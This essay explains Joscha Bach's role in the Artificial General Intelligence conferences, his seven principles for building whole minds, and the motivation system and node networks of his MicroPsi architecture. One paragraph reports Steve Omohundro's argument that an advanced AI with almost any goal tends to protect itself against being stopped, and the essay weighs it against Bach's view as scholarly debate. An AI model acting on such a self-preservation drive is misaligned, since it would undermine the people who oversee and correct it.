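# Joscha Bach and the Artificial General Intelligence conferences

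## How the AGI conferences began, and how Bach came to them

Joscha Bach is a German cognitive scientist and AI researcher. He designed MicroPsi, a software architecture for agents that have needs and emotions as well as knowledge, and he has taken part in the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) conferences since the first one met in Memphis, Tennessee, in March 2008. He believes that people who want a machine with general intelligence should build whole minds, in which perception, memory, motivation and action work together, instead of refining separate methods and hoping that the results will add up to a mind. It is hard to settle whether he was right, but the conferences are a good place to look for evidence, because most of the people who came to them shared his goal and had no agreed way to reach it.

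### Some terms

Narrow AI is a system, or a research programme, aimed at one task or a small family of tasks. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Ben Goertzel, one of the founders of the conferences, used it in his opening talk in Memphis. An attendee photographed his slides and posted them with notes on Flickr, in *All Photos Tagged artificialgeneralintelligence*. According to the notes, Deep Blue beats people at chess until someone changes the rules, as in Fischer Random Chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. A human then has to adapt the program. Artificial general intelligence is machine intelligence that works across domains. A system that had it would work out the new game without such help, and could also learn driving or bookkeeping. Since 2008 the phrase has also been the name of the research community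 around the conferences.

A cognitive architecture is a design for the parts of a mind that stay the same as its knowledge changes, and for how those parts work together. In slides for a course at the MIT Media Lab, Bach (2015) drew one with perception, action, long-term memory, a world model, a "mental stage", a component that selects actions and a motivational system that chooses among motives. If such an agent runs low on water, the motivational system makes finding water the current goal, memory supplies the place where the agent last drank, and action selection sends it there. Bach also called for "whole, testable architectures", meaning designs that cover all the functions a mind needs, so that researchers can test them together. Testing them together matters because a memory component that does well on a memory test can still be useless to the component that plans.

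Two ideas from the philosophy of mind underlie this. One is functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the job it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. If a state makes a creature look out for threats, drop what it was doing and get away, then on this view it is fear, whether nerve cells or transistors produce it. Somebody who hopes to build a mind in software needs functionalism or something close to it, since otherwise even the best possible program would only imitate a mind.

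The other idea is grounding, or tying a system's symbols to perception and action so that they have meaning for the system itself. A database can store the sentence "lemons are sour" without linking the word "lemons" to actual lemons. A robot that has picked lemons out of a bowl by their colour, and has an acid sensor, has at least the beginnings of such a link.

### Why a separate conference

In May 2006 Goertzel, who worked at a company called Novamente, helped run a small AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. In 2007 he announced a larger, more formal conference, which he hoped would play a major part in "crystallizing AGI as a coherent and critical field of research". Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis, the author of *Artificial Minds*, chaired it. Goertzel and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, led the programme committee.

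Williams (2007), in *CFP*, circulated the organisers' first call for papers that April. The organisers wrote that AI began as an attempt to build "thinking machines" with human-like general intelligence, and that when this proved very difficult, researchers turned to specific tasks in narrow domains as steps along the way. Now, they wrote, more and more researchers saw a return to the original goal as both necessary and feasible. Their evidence for this trend was rather thin. They pointed to the success of several smaller AGI meetings, at least one of which Goertzel himself had helped to organise. But to justify a conference, they needed only enough people who wanted to work on the old problem and had no meeting devoted to it.

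The organisers said they would accept any technique, from symbolic reasoning and neural networks to simulated evolution, robotics and pure mathematics, including approaches they "have never heard of". They preferred concrete projects that were based on a coherent theory of intelligence "as a whole", had an engineering plan for implementing that theory on a computer, and had already produced some practical or theoretical results.

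This resembles Bach's position but is weaker, so it doesn't show that the founders had adopted his view before he arrived. A theory of intelligence as a whole need not be a design for a whole mind. The clearest example is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that behaves optimally, which Marcus Hutter, a member of the programme committee, had developed. AIXI covers intelligence in general if anything does, and it would easily have met the organisers' first condition, yet it has no separate memory, no emotions and no motivational system in Bach's sense. The call committed the field to a goal but left open whether researchers should pursue it by studying parts of the mind or the whole.

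The founders also worked with the AI profession. By September, the conference had the cooperation of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading professional body for AI researchers, which was also listed as a sponsor. Both details appear in *CFP* (Klein, 2007), a later version of the call that moved the deadline from 30 September to 15 October.

Wang, Goertzel and Franklin retold the same history in the preface to the proceedings they edited, *Artificial General Intelligence 2008* (2008). They added that the response had been stronger than they expected, and that at this stage the field should hear ideas "with various degrees of maturity", from position papers to working systems. They also hoped that such meetings would "help catalyze the self-organization of a vital AGI research community". The organisers of the second conference, held a year later in Arlington,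 Virginia, received 67 papers and accepted 33 as full papers and another 13 as position papers. Goertzel (2009), in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, described the series as the only major conference series devoted wholly to building systems with general intelligence at the human level and beyond.

### Bach's route to Memphis

Bach came as an author and sat on neither the organising committee nor the programme committee. He studied computer science and philosophy in Berlin and New Zealand, according to the speaker's biography in Chaos Computer Club's *Joscha*, and took his first degree at the Humboldt University of Berlin in 2000. The earliest entry in the bibliography dblp's *Joscha Bach* is a 1999 paper with Ian Witten on text compression. He then worked on robot football for several years with Hans-Dieter Burkhard's Humboldt team, which produced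 papers on how a robot can work out where it is on the pitch and how a program can predict what other players will do. All of this work concerned particular methods for particular tasks. His direction changed with Psi theory, in which the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner describes how needs, emotion and thought jointly steer action. Bach's software grew out of an architecture for emotional agents which the MicroPsi Project calls the Artificial Emotion Project, and the first papers under the name MicroPsi appeared in 2003. He wrote his doctoral thesis, dated March 2007, at the University of Osnabrück, with Dörner, Burkhard and Kai-Uwe Kühnberger as advisers.

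Bach's work on Dörner's theory was partly translation. Dörner had written as a psychologist, and according to the summary in MicroPsi Project's *From Artificial Intelligence to Artificial Consciousness*, the theory had had little effect on how computer scientists discussed agents. In *Designing Agents with MicroPsi Node Nets*, Bach and Vuine (2003) set out to restate it more abstractly and formally, and to extend it where an implementation needed more. At the 2006 German AI conference in Bremen, Bach went further. In *MicroPsi*, Bach, Bauer and Vuine (2007) presented Psi theory as a candidate for a cognitive architecture that deals with how motivation and emotion affect the rest of thinking.

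Before 2008 Bach published mainly in two communities, cognitive modelling and German AI. Cognitive modelling researchers write programs that reproduce how people think and behave. Bach gave MicroPsi papers at the International Conference on Cognitive Modeling in Bamberg in 2003 and again in 2006, when he also taught a tutorial there with Dörner. In German AI, MicroPsi Project's *Publications regarding the project* lists papers at the annual German AI conference in 2003 and 2006, at its workshops in 2002, 2004 and 2007, and at MATES, a conference on multi-agent systems, in 2003. It also lists a few papers from other venues, such as a European cognitive science conference in Delphi in 2007. It lists nothing from an AGI meeting before 2008.

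The AGI conference in Memphis offered Bach a place where trying to cover a whole mind was a respectable aim. A cognitive modeller can fairly ask how well MicroPsi matches human behaviour, and an AI researcher can fairly ask whether it beats other agents at some task. A project that tries to cover a whole mind in outline may do badly on both tests for years.

### The first conference

AGI-08 ran from 1 to 3 March 2008 in a hall with about 190 seats at the University of Memphis. Its paper list is headed "49 Accepted" but has 50 entries: 32 full papers, 9 short position statements and 9 papers from a workshop held after the main conference.

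Goertzel's opening slides admitted that there was "nothing close to a consensus" on the right path to human-level AGI. He was still optimistic, and thought that the scientific and technical setting left researchers "poised for dramatic AGI progress". He counted fast networked computers among the things already in hand and remarked that hardware was not the problem. This matters for the argument about architectures, because if the hardware was good enough in 2008, then researchers lacked the right design, which is what an architect of minds offers. If the hardware was far too weak, a good method might have been failing for lack of computing power, and nobody in the hall could have told it from a bad one.

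Another of Goertzel's slides came closer to a technical argument for building whole systems. He raised the question, still open at the time, of whether an integrated design could let several AI algorithms "quell each others' combinatorial explosions". A combinatorial explosion happens when the number of possibilities a program has to search multiplies with every step, until no computer can get through them. A reasoning program on its own may face too many possible inferences, but a memory that flags which ones proved useful in similar cases might make the search manageable. If so, testing the methods separately will make each look worse than it is.

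Speakers in the session on architectures understood the job very differently. John Laird presented Soar, which had until then relied on a small number of modules and purely symbolic representations. The major additions he reported were non-symbolic representations, new ways of learning and new long-term memories. This can be taken as support for Bach, since a design meant to be economical turned out to need more of the parts of a mind. A sceptic could answer that Laird was adding methods one at a time, and that this is a good way to make progress.

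David Friedlander and Franklin used LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent) to explain theory of mind, the ability to attribute intentions and other mental states to others and to act accordingly. They worked through an experiment with monkeys that they had picked for its simplicity. John Pollock of the University of Arizona had built OSCAR on his own philosophical work about knowledge and practical reasoning. According to the notes on Flickr, it was fully implemented.

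Kühnberger, Bach's adviser, and six colleagues presented a system called I-Cog, which is perhaps the best illustration of why someone would insist on studying whole systems. Most symbolic systems more or less rely on their data being consistent. But in a mind with many different modules, the modules will sometimes contradict each other, and the contradictions can damage the entire system. Kühnberger and his colleagues proposed that the system learn from each contradiction by reorganising its knowledge. A researcher who works on a single module can miss these conflicts altogether.

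Many papers had little to do with architectures of this kind. Sergey Pankov proposed a way to approximate AIXI, which no computer can calculate exactly. Hugo de Garis described a four-year grant of 3 million RMB to build an "artificial brain" in China from some 15,000 neural-network modules, which his team would evolve one at a time. Brian Milch of MIT argued that a system with human-level performance on open-ended tasks would need a huge amount of knowledge about the world, and that learning from online text, images and video was the most feasible way to supply it. He had in mind a Bayesian probability model that would form hypotheses and weigh them by how well they explained the data. Still, the programme included from the start the idea that general ability might come mainly from learning on a very large scale, with the design of the mind's parts secondary.

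Nobody had yet built a whole mind. Marc Pickett, Don Miner and Tim Oates drew up a list of phenomena that a generally intelligent system should exhibit, and in *Artificial General Intelligence 2008* they wrote that they knew of few systems that addressed "more than a handful" of them and of none that could explain them all. The architects could say that only their approach aimed at the full list, but they couldn't yet say that it was working.

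The workshop afterwards dealt with the social and ethical consequences of AGI. Its programme, on the AGI-08 website, also includes the paper in which David Hart and Goertzel described OpenCog, an open-source framework for combining several kinds of reasoning and learning.

Bach's talk comes directly after Goertzel's introduction in the programme of AGI-08, as the first item in a session called "Overview of AGI Research". "Seven Principles of Synthetic Intelligence" drew lessons for building minds from five decades of AI. The session had three other talks. One was "Four Paths to AI", a short position paper by Jonathan Connell and Kenneth Livingston. In another, Wlodzislaw Duch, Richard Oentaryo and Michel Pasquier critically surveyed the existing cognitive architectures and asked how useful any of them were for creating AGI.

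Wang spoke on "What Do You Mean by 'AI'?". He had his own AGI design, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). The attendee who took the photographs remembered Wang's point that "We should not rule out other forms of intelligence." Bach had started from a theory of human psychology. If Wang was right, a machine might be intelligent without closely resembling a person, and a list of the parts of the human mind would be one of several possible guides to building it. After the talks, Bach, Connell, Wang and Duch held a panel discussion, chaired by Eric Baum.

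## The 2008 paper and its seven principles

Bach's paper fills pages 63 to 74 of the AGI-08 proceedings. Bach thought that anyone who wanted to return to AI's original project should first understand why most AI researchers had given it up, and he turned the answer into seven pieces of advice. In paraphrase:

1. Build whole architectures, and make them functionalist.
2. Avoid methodologism, Bach's word for letting a favourite method, rather than a question about minds, decide what to study.
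3. Aim at the big picture.
4. Ground the system.
5. Do not wait for robot bodies.
6. Build autonomous systems that have their own motives.
7. Do not expect intelligence simply to emerge.

Quotewise, a site that takes its quotations from Wikiquote, has passages by Bach on most of these subjects. It doesn't name the works they come from, but they fit the paper closely and give more of his reasons.

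### The reasons behind the advice

Bach described the field's decline much as the conference's organisers did, but he put more emphasis on its split into logic, neural learning, case-based reasoning, robotics, artificial life and other domains, each with its own goals and methods. He wrote that so few people still studied intelligence itself that the original idea now needed a new name, artificial general intelligence.

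Methodologism explains how this could happen without anybody deciding on it. A student might learn to write planning programs and become good at it. She then looks for problems that planners can solve, and her colleagues reward her for faster planners. Twenty years later she is an expert, but her work has no particular bearing on how a mind plans. As a remedy, Bach (2015) wrote in *Possible Minds*, his MIT course slides, that methods should focus on the components and performances that intelligence needs.

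He also blamed outsiders. He wrote that people who distrusted technological hubris, and the factions that once opposed evolutionary theory, had greeted AI's retreat into engineering with "a chorus of glee". This is hard to test, and a more mundane explanation is that the early programs didn't do what their builders had promised. Bach accepted that too. In another passage on Quotewise, he attributed the funding cuts for cognitive AI to both broken promises and cultural opposition.

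When Bach asked for functionalist architectures, he was asking researchers to be explicit. In a passage on Quotewise, he wrote that they need to make clear which entities they are studying, what constitutes those entities, and how a model can capture them. For example, a programmer who wants a game character to get angry could just add a variable called "anger" and raise it whenever somebody insults the character, but only the name would connect this number with anger. A functionalist has to specify that anger has a target, narrows attention, and makes attack more tempting and careful planning less so. The character therefore needs a way to recognise who insulted it, a memory of the insult, attention that can narrow, and plans for anger to interrupt. This is why "whole" and "functionalist" belong in the same principle. If a mental state works mostly by affecting other parts of the mind, nobody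 can model it properly without modelling those parts.

In his slides, Bach complained that even well-known classical cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R tend to treat cognition "as an isolated problem solving capability". Bach (2009) set out his alternative over 400 pages in *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence PSI*. The publisher's description of the book makes a similar criticism, that most models cover only problem solving and reasoning, or treat perception and motivation as separate modules. The criticism was already a little unfair to Soar, which Laird was extending when he spoke in Memphis.

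Bach thought psychologists had mostly stopped trying to supply the big picture. Behaviourism, which held that psychology should deal only with observable behaviour, had nearly destroyed the overarching theories of the mind. The cognitive psychologists who came afterwards measured how groups of people did in isolated experiments. Bach pointed out that physicists routinely postulate unknown entities and then look for evidence for or against them, while psychologists shy away from this. He allowed that Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, might be an exception.

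On Quotewise, Bach compares the designer of a unified architecture to the cartographers who drew the first maps. The comparison works up to a point. An early world map gets most of the coastlines wrong, but it gives sailors something to correct, and nobody would have produced it by collecting harbour charts. However, coastlines exist whether or not anyone draws them, and it is less obvious that a real border exists between memory and emotion.

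Bach proposed grounding as an answer to programs that worked only because their programmers confined them to tiny worlds. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from around 1970, could discuss and move coloured blocks on a simulated table, but could handle nothing beyond that table. Bach thought AI systems would probably need symbols that stay tied to perception. In his account, a concept is a layered set of constraints on sensory data rather than a pointer to a thing in reality. His slides give the example of a realistic tree in computer graphics, which may have 130,000 polygons. Its shape and colour vary with the viewing angle, so a stored picture of one tree is of little use for recognising another. Trees instead share a schema with a stem, a connection to the ground, and foliage. Seeing a tree therefore partly involves guessing "tree" and checking the guess against the senses.

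Bach had worked on robot football for years, but he did not think that grounding an AGI required a robot. He described the universe as, for all practical purposes, a "pattern generator", and on Quotewise he judges a world model by how adequately it encodes sensory patterns, regardless of whether it is true of reality. A simulated world also generates patterns. A team that gets a robot to perform well in a physical environment hasn't necessarily solved the problems of AGI, and may have spent most of its time on motors and balance. Bach left open whether robots or virtual agents would get there first. Virtual worlds contain only the regularities their programmers put in, so a careless designer could end up with one as limited as SHRDLU's.

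The advice to build autonomous systems came from Bach's definition of intelligence. A specialised, unintelligent method can usually achieve a single fixed goal, such as winning at chess. General intelligence, he wrote, also includes setting novel goals and, most importantly, exploration. Becoming clever isn't enough to make an agent want things, and Bach saw no reason to assume it would want even to preserve itself. All directed behaviour depends on a motivational system, and somebody has to design that system, if only by setting up an evolutionary process that produces it.

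At the workshop after AGI-08, Steve Omohundro presented "The Basic AI Drives", which is on the conference's paper list. He disagreed with Bach about self-preservation, arguing that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself unless its designers prevent it, because it can't pursue its goal if it no longer exists. The two views are partly compatible, since Omohundro assumed that the system already has a goal and Bach asked where goals come from. But if Omohundro was right, Bach was wrong about self-preservation, and a designer who gives a system one motive may unintentionally give it several others.

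The warning about emergence concerned one of the two main families of architecture in cognitive science. In this family, designers start with a distributed system that could behave in an astronomical number of ways, and constrain it until only intelligent behaviour is left. In the other, classical family, they give the system a language of thought and rules for manipulating it. Bach granted that the distributed approach might seem more natural, but wrote that planning and language were much harder to get out of such a system. This was a reasonable description of the field in 2008. It is also the closest of the seven principles to a forecast, so it is the one that later developments in machine learning could most easily contradict.

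### From interdependence to whole architectures

Most of the other principles help with the first. They tell the builder of a whole architecture what to include and what not to wait for. The case for building one at all can be reconstructed like this:

1. The functions of a mind depend on one another. What an agent should notice depends on what it wants, and what it can plan depends on what it remembers.
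2. So how good a design for one function is depends on the designs of the others.
3. So a researcher who tests one function by itself can't tell whether the design would serve a mind.
4. Separate fields choose their methods and tests by their own standards, and nothing in those standards makes their results fit together.
5. So the results of separate fields probably won't add up to a mind.
6. AGI research aims at a mind.
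7. So AGI research must build whole architectures.

An example shows what is right about the early steps. Suppose memory A recalls 95% of the facts it has stored and takes a second for each, while memory B recalls 80% and takes a thousandth of a second. A scores higher on a recall test. But if each is connected to a planner that consults memory ten thousand times per decision, one decision takes almost three hours with A and ten seconds with B. Let *S*(*m*, *p*) be how well the whole system does with memory *m* and planner *p*. If *S*(*m*, *p*) = *f*(*m*) + *g*(*p*), two laboratories can each improve their own term without communicating. But if there is also a term that depends on *m* and *p* together, the best memory for one planner may be a poor one for another.

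But the example also shows that the memory laboratory only needed to know how often the planner would call. Similarly, a heart depends on the lungs, but physiologists learn a great deal from one on a laboratory bench because they know roughly what the rest of the body supplies and demands. So interdependence shows that people need to know what passes between the parts, not that they can't study them separately. Bach could reply that in 2008 nobody knew this for minds, and that the way to find out was to sketch the whole. That is a good reply, but it only supports having some researchers sketch whole architectures to guide the others, which is much weaker than the conclusion that AGI research must build them.

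### Thórisson's densely coupled minds

Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University, who later helped edit the proceedings of the fourth AGI conference, had a better argument against studying parts. He called the mind a heterogeneous, large, densely coupled system. It has many different parts, many connections between them, and little duplication, so every part matters to an explanation of the whole. In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (2009), he compared the mind to an ecosystem, which nobody could understand by studying one lake and three animal species.

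Bach argued that dividing up a problem works only if somebody later combines the results, and that theories developed separately may have incompatible assumptions. Physicists and chemists managed to combine theories, but it took centuries. He thought AI researchers had made things worse by dividing their subject according to possible applications, with little guidance from theory.

A better division of the system might answer this last point, but Thórisson's case is harder to answer because he emphasizes functions that run through the entire system, such as attention and learning. A laboratory can't easily improve attention separately, because attention distributes the machine's resources to everything else. It has no single connection to the rest of the system like the one between the memory and the planner.

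Bach could welcome all this, but not Thórisson's conclusion from it that research would have to move to architectures that organise themselves and write their own code. Thórisson had spent a decade building integrated systems by hand. One, built with researchers at Honda, let the ASIMO robot play board games with children. Another was an artificial radio host that learned during conversation to avoid interruptions and awkward pauses. His group's systems had grown to more than 80 modules. The builders fixed how the modules communicated, so the architecture could not reorganise itself, and some modules, such as bought-in speech recognition, could not be changed at all. Better engineering methods let teams build larger systems, but Thórisson judged the improvement "at best linear".

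If this is right, a team that programs the parts of Dörner's theory one by one will run into the same limit, even if the theory is complete. Thórisson agreed that the mind has to work as a whole but doubted that people could design the whole. Bach's best answer is that even a system that grows needs a starting point, and its designers must still choose what it perceives and what motivates it. That may be true, but a starting point requires much less design than a finished architecture.

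### What kind of whole

A later position paper for the AGI community, *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* by Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, supported the diagnosis of methodologism. The three credited earlier discussions with Bach for prompting some of their opinions. They argued that AI and cognitive science had begun with a shared interest in all kinds of minds, but that AI researchers had then retreated into computer science and cognitive scientists into human psychology.

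They also gave a more specific reason for not dividing up the research. Researchers had begun to study several kinds of learning separately, including learning from a stream of data, learning from a single example, learning that transfers between tasks and learning over a lifetime. An ordinary algorithm treats the same problem the same way each time. Wang and his co-authors thought that learning in a mind has no such fixed procedure, and that each small step depends on the system's history and situation. They argued that once researchers model learning this way, the separate topics become features of one process, and that splitting them up makes AGI harder.

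This kind of wholeness differs from Bach's because it concerns one process with many features, while Bach wanted many components that work together. Someone could accept either idea without the other. Wang and colleagues also gave a more precise version of the point Wang had made in Memphis about other forms of intelligence. They argued that some features of human thought may be accidents of our history, and that AGI needs a reason why any intelligent system should have them. Bach's functionalism gives him a way to provide such a reason, but he has to do so separately for each part. If he puts arousal in his agent, for example, he has to explain what it does for an agent that isn't a person.

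### Learning, and Milch's alternative

Bach attacked methodologism and had neural learning on his list of insulated domains, but he didn't reject learning methods. In a passage on Quotewise he writes that distributed, non-symbolic approaches suit many learning and control tasks but have trouble with reasoning and language, while symbolic systems are hard to ground and to scale up to changing environments. He wanted representations that combine the two. His slides list learning first among problem-solving abilities, ahead of planning, reasoning and analogy. He rejected research that starts with a learning method and then looks for uses, and he rejected the hope that the method would make the rest of the design unnecessary.

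Milch came close to that hope in Memphis, with his proposal that a system get its knowledge of the world through Bayesian learning from online data. This kind of learning has a simple rule at its centre. For a hypothesis *h* and data *d*,

*P*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *P*(*d* | *h*) × *P*(*h*).

The probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to how well it predicted the data times how probable it was beforehand. If a video shows a cup sliding behind a box and coming out on the other side, "it is the same cup" predicts this better than "one cup vanished and a similar one appeared". After enough videos, a learner could come to expect hidden objects to still exist, without anyone having built a component for it.

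The charge of methodologism doesn't really apply to Milch, who started by asking what a human-level system needs. His answer was knowledge, while Bach's was organisation. Each could object to the other's plan. A hand-built architecture with little knowledge of the world can't do much, however well organised it is. A Bayesian learner can weigh only the hypotheses its designers give it, so they still have to decide whether it can represent objects, events or people's intentions. Those decisions bring back some of Bach's architecture. How much they bring back depends on what a learner can achieve with a very general set of hypotheses, and in 2008 nobody had the data or the computers to find out.

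Milch's learner would also have no goals of its own. Whether this is a defect depends on whether AGI research aims at a mind, as Bach claimed. If AGI only has to work across domains, a system that answers any question and solves any problem people give it might qualify without such goals. Bach counted setting novel goals as part of general intelligence, so for him such a system would not qualify. A reader who wants a capable machine and doesn't care whether it is a mind can reject his conclusion without disputing anything he said about interdependence.

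### How to tell whether a whole architecture is getting better

Bach wrote that an environment with fixed tasks, in which agents pursue goals set in advance, is not a good benchmark for AGI. He had a point, because people get very good at building special-purpose programs for fixed tests. But rejecting such benchmarks also made his own work harder to judge. A benchmark lets everyone see when a new planner is slower than the old one, while a team whose whole architecture does badly at everything can always attribute the results to its being unfinished.

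His own standard came from science. He writes on Quotewise that a functionalist psychology makes predictions that experiments can refute, and that the simplest model that produces the behaviour in question is preferable. This standard works fairly well for a theory of human beings, but less well for a machine that need not resemble one. It is also hard to apply to any architecture with a dozen interacting parts, because any of them may be to blame when a prediction fails, and the builder can usually adjust one until the model fits.

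Another test, removing a part to see what the agent can no longer do, can show that a design needs the part but not that a mind does. Thórisson reported that his integrated systems broke when he removed any one piece, and they were nowhere near general intelligence. A better test might be to move the agent to an unfamiliar environment, forbid the programmers to modify it, and record which goals it finds for itself and how many it reaches. That would suit Bach's emphasis on exploration, and researchers could use it to compare two architectures.

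Even so, the seven principles don't specify a result that would count against building whole architectures. On Quotewise, Bach described MicroPsi as "an attempt to embody the principles", but if MicroPsi disappointed, the reason could always be that Dörner's theory was wrong or that the team was too small.

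## MicroPsi at the conferences and the work with Goertzel, 2009–2015

Bach's principles are easier to judge in MicroPsi, where he had to specify what an agent needs and how it chooses what to do. The MicroPsi Project's publication list has no AGI conference paper by him from 2009 or 2010. He returned in August 2011, when the fourth conference met at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011), include his paper "A Motivational System for Cognitive AI" and one by Goertzel and two colleagues who had adapted the same theory for OpenCog.

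In Psi theory, a mind exists to keep a creature's needs near their target levels in a world that keeps disturbing them. Perception, memory and planning all serve this purpose. *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (Bach 2016), a set of slides for an MIT course, describes general intelligence as a by-product of solving a very specific class of control problems. On this view, it makes little sense to leave motivation until last when designing an intelligent system.

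### What a MicroPsi agent needs

Every MicroPsi agent has a fixed list of demands. A demand is a need with a target level, such as a certain amount of water in the body. When the level is off target, the agent gets an urge, a signal that grows with the gap. Thirst, for example, is the urge produced by the demand for water. In Bach's simulations, the physiological demands were fuel, water and intactness. Agents used up fuel and water by acting, especially by moving, and hazards damaged their bodies, which had an effect similar to pain.

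The cognitive demands explain why an agent explores. One is certainty, which an agent loses when it meets an unknown object, recognises something but doesn't know what to do with it, or sees events go differently than it expected. Correct predictions restore certainty, even predictions of something bad, so an agent that correctly expects to get hurt gains some certainty while it loses intactness. Another is competence, which depends on how well the agent has been meeting its demands in general. It draws the agent towards problems of medium difficulty, where success is possible but not guaranteed. Bach also proposed a demand for aesthetics, meaning better and more economical representations, but he hadn't implemented it by 2011.

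The social demand is affiliation. Agents satisfy it by sending each other "legitimacy signals", which are roughly smiles, and they can also send the equivalent of frowns. Ignoring a plea for help increases an agent's need for approval, and helping earns approval, so one agent may help another without a separate altruistic motive. Bach admitted that this part of the model was fragmentary, but he had found that experimenters could steer the agents with only the prospect of a smile or a frown.

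The agent learns its goals, so they are not on the list. If it eats some berries and its need for food shrinks, a pleasure signal strengthens the link in memory between hunger and eating berries, and then the links to the events that led up to the meal. The next time the agent is hungry, the urge activates this memory, and getting to the berries becomes a goal. In a world without berries, the same demands would lead to other goals. Bach's agents could set novel goals in this way, an ability he counted as part of general intelligence.

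However, every goal must trace back to a demand that the designer put in. If someone spends years on a theorem with no practical use, a follower of Psi theory must attribute this to certainty, competence, aesthetics or the wish for approval. That may be right, but these demands are so flexible that it is hard to think of any human behaviour that would refute the theory.

### How it chooses

An agent usually has several urges at once and can pursue only one goal at a time. In Bach's 2011 paper, the strength of a motive is

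*strength* = *urge* × (*general competence* + *specific competence*).

Specific competence is the agent's estimate of how likely it is to satisfy a given urge by a method it knows. General competence is a running average of the agent's recent successes and failures, and works like self-confidence when the agent knows no method. Together they represent expected success.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent with a general competence of 0.2 is looking for energy. Its urge for energy is 0.6 and its specific competence at finding energy is 0.3, so its expected success is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and the strength of the motive is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Its urge for company is 0.4 and its specific competence at finding company is 0.7, so its expected success is 0.9 and the strength of the motive is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. On these figures alone, the agent would switch to looking for company. But Bach adds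 a bonus, the selection threshold, to whichever motive the agent is already pursuing. With a threshold of 0.10, energy scores 0.40 and the agent keeps looking for it. If the urge for company grows to 0.45, company scores 0.405 and the agent switches. Without the bonus, an agent with two nearly equal needs could go back and forth between them and satisfy neither.

To account for deadlines, Bach suggested adding urgency to the urge, with urgency estimated as the time the agent needs divided by the time it has left. If the only possible companion is two minutes away and leaving in twenty, the urgency is 0.1. Company then scores (0.4 + 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.45, and the agent should go now.

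If a run of successes raises the agent's general competence from 0.2 to 0.6, energy now scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and company 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52, so energy wins even without the bonus. (Expected success can exceed 1 in this formula, so it is not a true probability, and Bach offered the sum only as an estimate.) As the agent grows more confident, it gives more weight to what it needs most and less to what it already knows how to do. This effect could support Bach's argument for whole minds, because someone who studied the choice of goals separately from the agent's record of success could easily miss it.

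### Modulators and emotion

Modulators are settings that change how the whole agent works. Activation, or arousal, rises with the strength of the urges and makes the agent more ready to act. Higher activation also lowers the resolution level, so the agent checks fewer details when it perceives or remembers something. The securing threshold controls how often the agent stops to look around and reflect. The selection threshold from the example is also a modulator, which makes the agent stubborn when set high and opportunistic when set low.

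Bach treated an emotional state in MicroPsi as a configuration of the modulators together with the urges, rather than as the output of a separate emotion component. An agent that is badly damaged and short of water will have high activation and a low resolution level, so it will act quickly and notice little, much like a frightened person. For the emotion to be about something, the agent also has to associate an object or situation with one of its demands. This functionalist account is more ambitious than listing emotions and the events that trigger them, but modulator settings alone can't distinguish every emotion. Shame and guilt, for instance, might involve similar levels of arousal, and the agent would need a fairly detailed understanding of itself and of what others think of it to tell them apart.

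Bach wrote that the names "pleasure center" and "displeasure center" did not imply that the agent experiences pleasure or displeasure. To experience these signals, it would have to observe them through its own perceptual system.

### The network underneath

At the next conference, *MicroPsi 2* (Bach, 2012) presented a complete rewrite of the software. The first version had grown to about 60,000 lines of Java between 2003 and 2009, and supporting it on different computers had become a lot of work, especially after other teams adopted it. The new version was written in Python, and users could build and watch agents in a web browser.

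Both versions store what an agent knows in a network of nodes. A node receives activation through its slots and passes it on through its gates, along links that have types and weights, the weights usually between −1 and 1. In an agent that can make tea, a *por* link leads from filling the kettle to boiling the water, and a *ret* link leads back. *Sub* and *sur* links connect the kettle with its handle and other parts. A *cat* link classifies the kettle as a container, with *exp* as its inverse, and *sym* and *ref* links connect the concept with the word "kettle".

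The types let the agent use one network for several purposes. If a gate has activation *α* and threshold *θ*, and the activator for its link type has the value *g*, then by default

*output* = *α* × *g* if *α* ≥ *θ*, and 0 otherwise.

When the activator for *por* links is zero, activation can't spread from one step of tea-making to the next, though it can still spread from the kettle to its parts. When the activator is one, the current step activates the next, and the agent can anticipate what comes next. Links grow stronger when the nodes at both ends are active together. Weak links can fade if the agent doesn't use them, but very strong ones never fade.

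Perception uses the same network. In Bach's slides, features in the environment trigger sensors, and activation spreads up to every object that might have these features, then back down to test each candidate. If one candidate remains, the agent has recognised the object. If several remain, it explores further, and if none remains, it has found something new. Because the resolution level limits how many features the agent checks, an agent under pressure is more likely to mistake one thing for another.

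This is Bach's attempt to combine symbolic and distributed representations, as he had called for in 2008. It is less unified than it looks, because some nodes, which Bach calls native modules, can contain any Python program. He mentions planning and neural learning as possible uses. If a programmer put a conventional planner inside such a node, the surrounding network would explain very little about how the agent plans.

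### What the agents did

Agents in the first version of MicroPsi explored virtual worlds, learned to classify things, took part in evolutionary simulations and controlled robots. They could remember episodes, make simple plans and carry out multi-level ones. In one simulated environment, some areas quickly drained the agents' water, and the agents learned to associate those areas with harm. In 2012 the second version was behind the first in some ways and had only a simple world for several agents. The project later added the block-building game Minecraft as an optional world and began designing social games to test the model of motivation.

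Bach's 2011 and 2012 papers contain no success rates for these agents and no comparison between MicroPsi and another architecture on the same task. The nearest thing is an evaluation of one version of the model against people in a problem-solving game. Bach called it successful and cited a 2002 book by Dörner and colleagues for the details. The evaluation is some evidence for the psychology, but little evidence of whether MicroPsi was getting closer to general intelligence.

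This is a serious gap by Bach's own standards. In 2011 he wrote that a model of motivation should support experiments comparing it with competing approaches, "so that progress can be measured", and suggested challenge problems, a competition or a suitable application. A fairly easy experiment would have been to freeze the modulators in half of the agents and see which half survived longer. If freezing them had made no difference, the case for including emotion in an architecture would have looked much weaker.

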